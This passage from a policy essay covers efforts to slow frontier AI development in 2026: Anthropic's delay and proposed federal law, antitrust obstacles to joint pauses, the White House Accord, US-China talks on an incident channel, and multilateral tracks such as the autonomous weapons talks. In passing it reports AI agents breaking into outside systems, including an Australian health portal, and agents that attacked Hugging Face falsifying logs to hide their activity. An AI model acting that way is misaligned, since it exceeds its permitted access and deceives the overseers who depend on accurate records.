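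Anthropic may have given up more when it held back its Mythos model earlier, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

### Would they accept binding rules?

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the prediction of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

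By November Amodei wanted Congress to take this choice away from companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five main elements:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.
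- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones.
- A regulator would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching safeguards.

Only the waiting period and the thresholds directly limit the pace of development. If a generation of models took six months to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add between a third and a half to that time, while Anthropic's own 14 days would add less than a tenth. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he prefers thresholds.

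Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, with developers required to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They would begin with monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

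OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Perplexity also does not show what a model will do when it can use tools or work with hundreds of copies of itself, the conditions in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside it.

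The statement leaves out who would enforce the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them. These omissions do not mean OpenAI opposes legislation. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and in September Altman said he would welcome consistent federal requirements. But judging by the two November texts, Anthropic has accepted more specific restraints.

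A company risks little by supporting a law until the law has a chance of passing, and the text its lobbyists give Congress probably reveals more about its position than an essay does. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei wrote the following month that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from liability. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both passages on his blog, thezvi, and strongly agrees with them. Both provisions would leave Anthropic more exposed than a single federal standard would, so if the revised bill contains them, that would be some evidence that the company is willing to accept constraints.

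### Why firms struggle to slow down together

Anthropic has warned that a pause by one developer would change who led without giving society a better way to make decisions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to stop training their strongest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused, since none could be sure that the others would. A common government rule would remove this doubt about domestic competitors.

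Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, after warning buyers that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its directors now have to justify a voluntary delay to those shareholders, but they would not have to justify one required by law. Shareholders would also gain less by moving their money to a rival under the same rule. But governments feel some of this pressure too. Axios puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so a slowdown that lowered share prices would also hurt voters' savings.

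Competition law is a different kind of obstacle because it can make a joint pause, the solution to the other two, illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few types, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the justification. A court could see a joint pause as one of these.

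Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI, since its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product.

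The legal risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies make a formal agreement with one another. The features that would make the pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

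Regulators have punished companies for agreeing to slow down technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made the public less safe, an AI slowdown is meant to make the public safer. But the case shows that companies can break competition law by limiting technical progress, even if they don't fix prices.

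On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They asked to represent other subscribers nationwide. A court may well decide that public replies to an essay are not an agreement, but such cases can take years, and a company that loses has to pay three times the damages.

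The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Anthropic's delay in November therefore carries much less legal risk than a joint pause would, though it also achieves less.

The government could reduce this legal obstacle through guidance or an exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidance would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from competition law.

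Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop at certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also deal with competitors and investors. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary arrangement instead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. CNA (2026) reported that the companies met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates for some of their commitments.

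By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls, including ones that prevent models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

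These commitments are useful after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. They also make it easier for a company to spend money on audits, since its main American competitors have promised to do the same. But a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as possible. The December commitments include no waiting period or capability threshold, and the companies hire their own auditors. Chinese developers are not part of the Accord.

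The arrangement also lacks penalties. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The same objection applies to the Accord's auditors. An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it to the board, but if the directors ignore the warning, the company has only broken a voluntary promise.

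The US government has used stronger powers when it saw a threat to national security. Besides the directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The administration can therefore impose restrictions that the companies did not volunteer for. It has done so for particular models that worried it, but has not tried to slow the whole industry.

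### Regulatory capture and publicity

Critics say AI firms ask for limits because they expect to benefit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading companies get rules that serve their own interests.

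This suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford tests, audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. A slowdown would also help whoever was ahead when it began, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill gave critics another reason to worry about who was writing the rules.

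Albergotti, who knows the industry well, thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the danger. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different defence, arguing that real regulatory capture happens over years and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI rules is public and the public is wary of the industry. Amodei's refusal to trade away state laws or liability also fits poorly with the charge of capture, since a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want both gone.

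Motives may matter less than the critics suggest. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, but the Montreal Protocol still cut emissions. It is more useful to ask whether a rule would reduce the danger even if its supporters profited from it. A threshold that applied only to the most capable models is more likely to do so than a licence that every small developer had to buy.

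The charge that the delay was for publicity is harder to answer. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also draws the line between the safety research that its 14-day rule allows and the capability research that it forbids. Even this critic believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in share-sale documents carries legal risk. But those documents did not commit the company to any particular safety standard.

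Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts. METR has already seen internal data at Anthropic and published findings that reflected poorly on the company, which says it wants to slow down. But evaluators still need the companies' permission, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

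Some of Anthropic's critics think it should go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

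Anthropic therefore asks for both a slower pace at home and tighter controls on China. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security. In an essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in compute. Amodei had already proposed in June that a coalition of democracies share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder.

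These positions are consistent if the main danger is a careless or hostile developer catching up, but harder to reconcile if the danger is the technology itself. The Toda Peace Institute objects that no single coalition of democracies can govern risks as large as the ones Amodei describes. A Chinese official could also object to the plan for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's. Anthropic has shown more willingness than the White House to slow American development, but it is no more willing to let China catch up.

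## What have the United States and China agreed?

A slowdown by American developers would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so a lasting slowdown depends partly on what the two governments agree to. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in other major military decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models can become.

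| Meeting | Result | Kind of limit | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One day of talks | None | Each government, in its own summary |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Uses | Both governments, in writing |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A decision to begin a formal dialogue on AI | None | China's foreign ministry, among others |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for incidents | Secrecy, if the two governments use the channel | Both governments, in writing |
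| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Uses | The US Treasury Secretary, on television |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Trump, at a press conference |

### The talks under Biden

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation. The two sides issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two countries held no second round before Biden left office.

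At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement between the two countries. The limit was easy to accept, because few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, and American policy had required human involvement since 2022. The statement set up no inspections, but neither country would gain much by breaking it. The main exception would be a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike and wanted an automatic way to retaliate.

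### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Stan (2026) points out that nobody signed anything on guardrails. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and said the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

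The first AI talks under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met mainly to discuss trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence. According to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two teams agreed to create the incident channel and to meet again before the end of the year.

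Because the same two officials handle trade and AI, they can exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. In November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip curbs, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

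After the Washington summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House version.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
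| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two sides' wording is so close that they must have negotiated it, and their only open disagreement is over what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, replied only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could keep discussing the matter. The ministry itself kept using "artificial intelligence".

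The name could matter if the two countries disagreed about whether to report an accident. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a government that wanted to hide an accident could use the researchers' narrower meaning and say that the model was not superintelligent. The Chinese wording makes that excuse harder to use.

A bigger gap is that neither text defines an "incident" or requires governments to report one. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further than the texts when he said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but he did not say how they would do so.

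### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent built by an American company broke into the network of a Chinese power plant, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. The example is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

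The American government would first have to find out about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US state-funded broadcaster, that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that includes such a requirement. Even a company that wants to report an incident may be slow to understand what happened, which would delay any warning sent over a hotline. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified logs to conceal their activity.

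The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo expects these to include cases where an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would clearly count under Triolo's description but might not under Chan's.

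A low threshold would catch more near misses, but the rival would also learn more about what a country's models can do and how often they escape control. Raising the threshold would keep more of this secret, but it might delay the first message until people were already hurt and angry. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The channel seems more useful for accidents, and for attacks by third parties such as criminals, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to admit it.

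The people who answer also need technical expertise. Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. A specialist is more likely than a diplomat to be able to explain why an agent behaved as it did and whether the company has stopped it.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably protecting sensitive information. In the power plant example, suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate. A simple denial should not change that estimate, because the United States would issue one whether or not it was guilty. Suppose instead that the denial comes with technical records that an innocent government could always supply and a guilty one could fake only one time in five. The chance of a deliberate attack then falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. But the same records might show how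 the agent got in and what else it could do, which American officials would not want to reveal to a rival.

An early warning could be convincing without revealing as much. An attacker would rarely alert its target before the target had noticed anything, so a prompt call is a sign of innocence. Calling that early again depends on companies reporting to their own government within hours.

The two militaries already have channels that could serve as a rough model for the AI channel. Under a maritime agreement, officers meet regularly to review rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime talks work from agreed rules, which the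 AI channel does not yet have.

Military channels have also failed when the two countries most needed them. China cancelled several of these talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its lifespan will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

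### Humans and military decisions

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the new dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

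Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Trump and Xi did put another security matter in writing that same day, when they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks.

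The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In the sentence above, it covers "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander approved a drone campaign and software then chose every target without human approval, the campaign would break the first version but satisfy the second, because a human took part in launching it.

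"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which was used in 2024. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He supports the understanding but warns that unless the two countries define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. They would still give the order, but would have little time to disagree. Liao also thinks there are too few detailed scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, so negotiators may not yet know which decisions to reserve for humans.

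The understanding is still broader than the one on nuclear weapons, and it would be valuable if both armies followed it. Bessent said Washington could accept it because it had "nothing to do with competition". He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

This fits the two-state model. Under a narrow limit, each state gives up only a small part of what it could gain by racing. If both g and l were a tenth of their earlier values, the danger needed to justify a one-off deal at k = 0.5 would fall from 8 to 0.8. A government can therefore accept a rule on military decisions while refusing a cap on training compute, even if it feels the rivalry strongly.

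Trump stated both halves of this position within two days. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). On 20 November, he told reporters in Washington that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described the announcement as a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

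The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that many countries write together. But "anything to control or stifle SI" would also cover a ceiling or waiting period negotiated with Xi alone. Only guardrails that leave the competition untouched, such as incident notices and human involvement in military decisions, fit everything he said. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

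The next meeting of the dialogue was due on 27 November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the date and that their teams had been working on the agenda, participants and topics. It is not clear whether the meeting took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi also planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why each side distrusts the talks

Bessent, who leads the American side, warned before Shenzhen that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI. American officials worry about Chinese cyberattacks and the theft of American technology, and Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in Washington. An official with these concerns would expect China to use any agreement to catch up, as Dodge and Hochberg predict. The cancelled military talks also give Americans a reason to expect delays, or no response in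 a crisis.

Chinese distrust is mainly about chips. The Treasury had helped draft the November chip rules, so Bessent was asking China to cooperate on AI safety while his department helped restrict China's access to computing power. In the CNBC interview where he announced the understanding on military decisions, he also said the United States had limited China's remote access to chips.

Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This fairly describes what Bessent and Trump have said in public. It explains why a Chinese official might see safety talks as part of an effort to contain China, though it doesn't show that Bessent and Trump's concern about the risks is insincere.

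China has its own reasons for keeping the talks friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. American sceptics can therefore suspect that China is interested in AI safety partly because it wants access to chips.

For a time, each government treated the same warnings about AI as a trick by the other. Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. A warning can make limits easier to accept only if officials believe it, and they are less likely to believe one they think serves their rival.

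The tone had improved by late September. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, but it also wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### Could the talks lead to a wider agreement?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the Washington summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

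Suppose, for example, that the United States leads by six months. American officials expect the lead to grow to nine months over the next two years, while Chinese officials expect to draw level. An agreement that froze the gap at six months would leave the United States with a lead three months shorter than it expects, and China six months further behind than it expects. No other gap would satisfy both countries on relative position alone, since the United States would want a lead of at least nine months and China would not accept any American lead. Japan signed the unequal naval treaty of 1922 because it expected to fall further behind without one, whereas China now expects to catch up without an agreement.

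Public statements suggest that both countries are optimistic about their own prospects. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own supply of chips. Chinese commentators expect American curbs to speed up China's self-sufficiency, and Trump concedes that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them. These forecasts could prevent a deal even if they are wrong. The two countries could still agree if they saw a shared danger that outweighed what each expected to lose, but neither government has publicly described a danger as that serious.

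Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. A president who believed the country was behind might fear that any contact would look like weakness. But Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

People who favour starting small do not dispute most of this. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence, though he expects little more from the current relationship.

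Their case is strongest where a narrow agreement creates something that a wider one would need. A government that makes companies report incidents learns more about what its own developers are doing, which it would need to know to enforce a ceiling or a waiting period. Technical staff who have handled a few false alarms together would know whom to call and how far to trust the answer. Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If their testers used similar methods, the governments would be closer to a common way of judging whether a model was too dangerous to release.

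Talks can also replace limits, because a government can cite them as proof that it is dealing with the danger while it keeps racing. The record so far gives some support to both views. In two years the subject has widened from the use of nuclear weapons to any major military operation. But while both governments published the Lima pledge, the Shenzhen understanding rests on Bessent's account. A law in either country requiring developers to report incidents would be better evidence of progress than another summit, because the channel cannot work without such a law.

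## What can agreements among many states add?

An OpenAI agent built outside Australia broke into the Australian government's health data portal, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. Many other countries are also exposed to AI built elsewhere and would get no warning from such a hotline. Several larger groups of states are now discussing AI. Their declarations of principle have attracted wide support, but the leading powers are much less supportive of texts that deal with weapons or ask for outside checks on frontier models.

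| Track | Latest result | Support | United States | China | What it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, two organisations | Signed | Signed | Nothing so far |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Next Dialogue in May 2027 | Open to all UN members | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Nothing directly |
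| Call for Control | Joint appeal, September 2026 | 22 leaders | Stayed out | Stayed out | Release of untested models |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Two-year mandate, November 2026 | Consensus of 128 states | Accepted the mandate, opposed binding rules | Accepted the mandate | Uses in weapons |
| REAIM summits on military AI | A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 45 states | Stayed out | Stayed out | Military uses, voluntarily |
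| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement, July 2026 | 29 states | Stayed out | Founder | Nothing so far |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The two rivals thus endorsed a framing of AI as a shared danger, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything about it.

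The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a limit on capabilities, although the promise came from companies rather than states. Sixteen developers, one of them Chinese, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained, among other things, that the text did not deal properly with national security.

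A year later the Trump administration did sign the declaration in New Delhi, and so did China. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The summits have gained signatures since 2023, but governments promised less in New Delhi than companies had promised in Seoul.

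### The United Nations and the Call for Control

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel cannot impose limits, but it could change what officials believe about the danger. Washington and Beijing have each dismissed warnings about AI as a trick that served the other, and a warning from experts of many nationalities is harder to dismiss that way. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the panel called the attack on Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. In the two-state model, a trusted warning would raise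 the D that both governments perceive. The American vote is a bad sign, because the government with the most advanced developers has already rejected the panel.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build political support for the next Dialogue in May 2027. Neither meeting can impose rules.

Some leaders want the UN to go further. On 21 September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The 22 signatories include the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They ask for mandatory pre-release testing by qualified outsiders who have enough access to the model. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they ask UN members to consider an institution that could verify compliance and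 call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general duties first and add specific limits later. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, as a model for technical standards, and to the IAEA as a model for verification. He said that countries do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology, so he would start with comparable tests and incident reports. Biometric Update reported that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

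Even if negotiations start, states would have to decide whether to accept one another's evaluations. If the United States tests a model and finds it safe, China has little reason to take its word, and vice versa. States would also have to decide whether an international body could punish violations or would leave that to national governments.

### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs.

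Most states want new rules. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, and nine states abstained, including China.

The American position had hardened since December 2024. In a similar vote that month, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the United States was not among the fifteen states that abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). One explanation is the change of administration. Another is that the later resolution called for more than the earlier one, which had called only for further consultations.

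The abstentions in 2024 show that states also avoid limits because of security concerns other than rivalry between great powers. Ukraine abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia. A government that fears invasion may see autonomous drones as a cheap way for a small army to hold off a large one. These states have little chance of leading in frontier AI, but they are as reluctant as China to give up the option of using such drones.

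Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" about autonomous weapons. China's definitions help it maintain that ambiguity. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed that states ban "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined as those that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and still develop most of the autonomous systems that worry campaigners.

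The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. An expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026), and negotiators could start from the report's draft text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from that text. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 members.

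The convention works by consensus, so support from half the states is not enough to adopt binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Washington had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while campaigners wanted a result in one year. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

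On 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the conference had missed an opportunity.

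Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties have agreed to write an instrument for the first time, after more than ten years of discussing one. But any of them can still block a binding text in 2028, including the states that did not want one in 2026. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that consensus tends to produce the lowest common denominator.

Some observers therefore want the willing states to negotiate elsewhere. States frustrated with the CCW have done this before, negotiating treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major military powers can make a weapon less acceptable and reduce its use, but its members may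 reconsider when a non-member threatens them.

Even a strong treaty would affect only a small part of the competition in AI. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and on those that target people, with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. A state could follow all of these rules and still train the largest model in the world.

### The REAIM declarations

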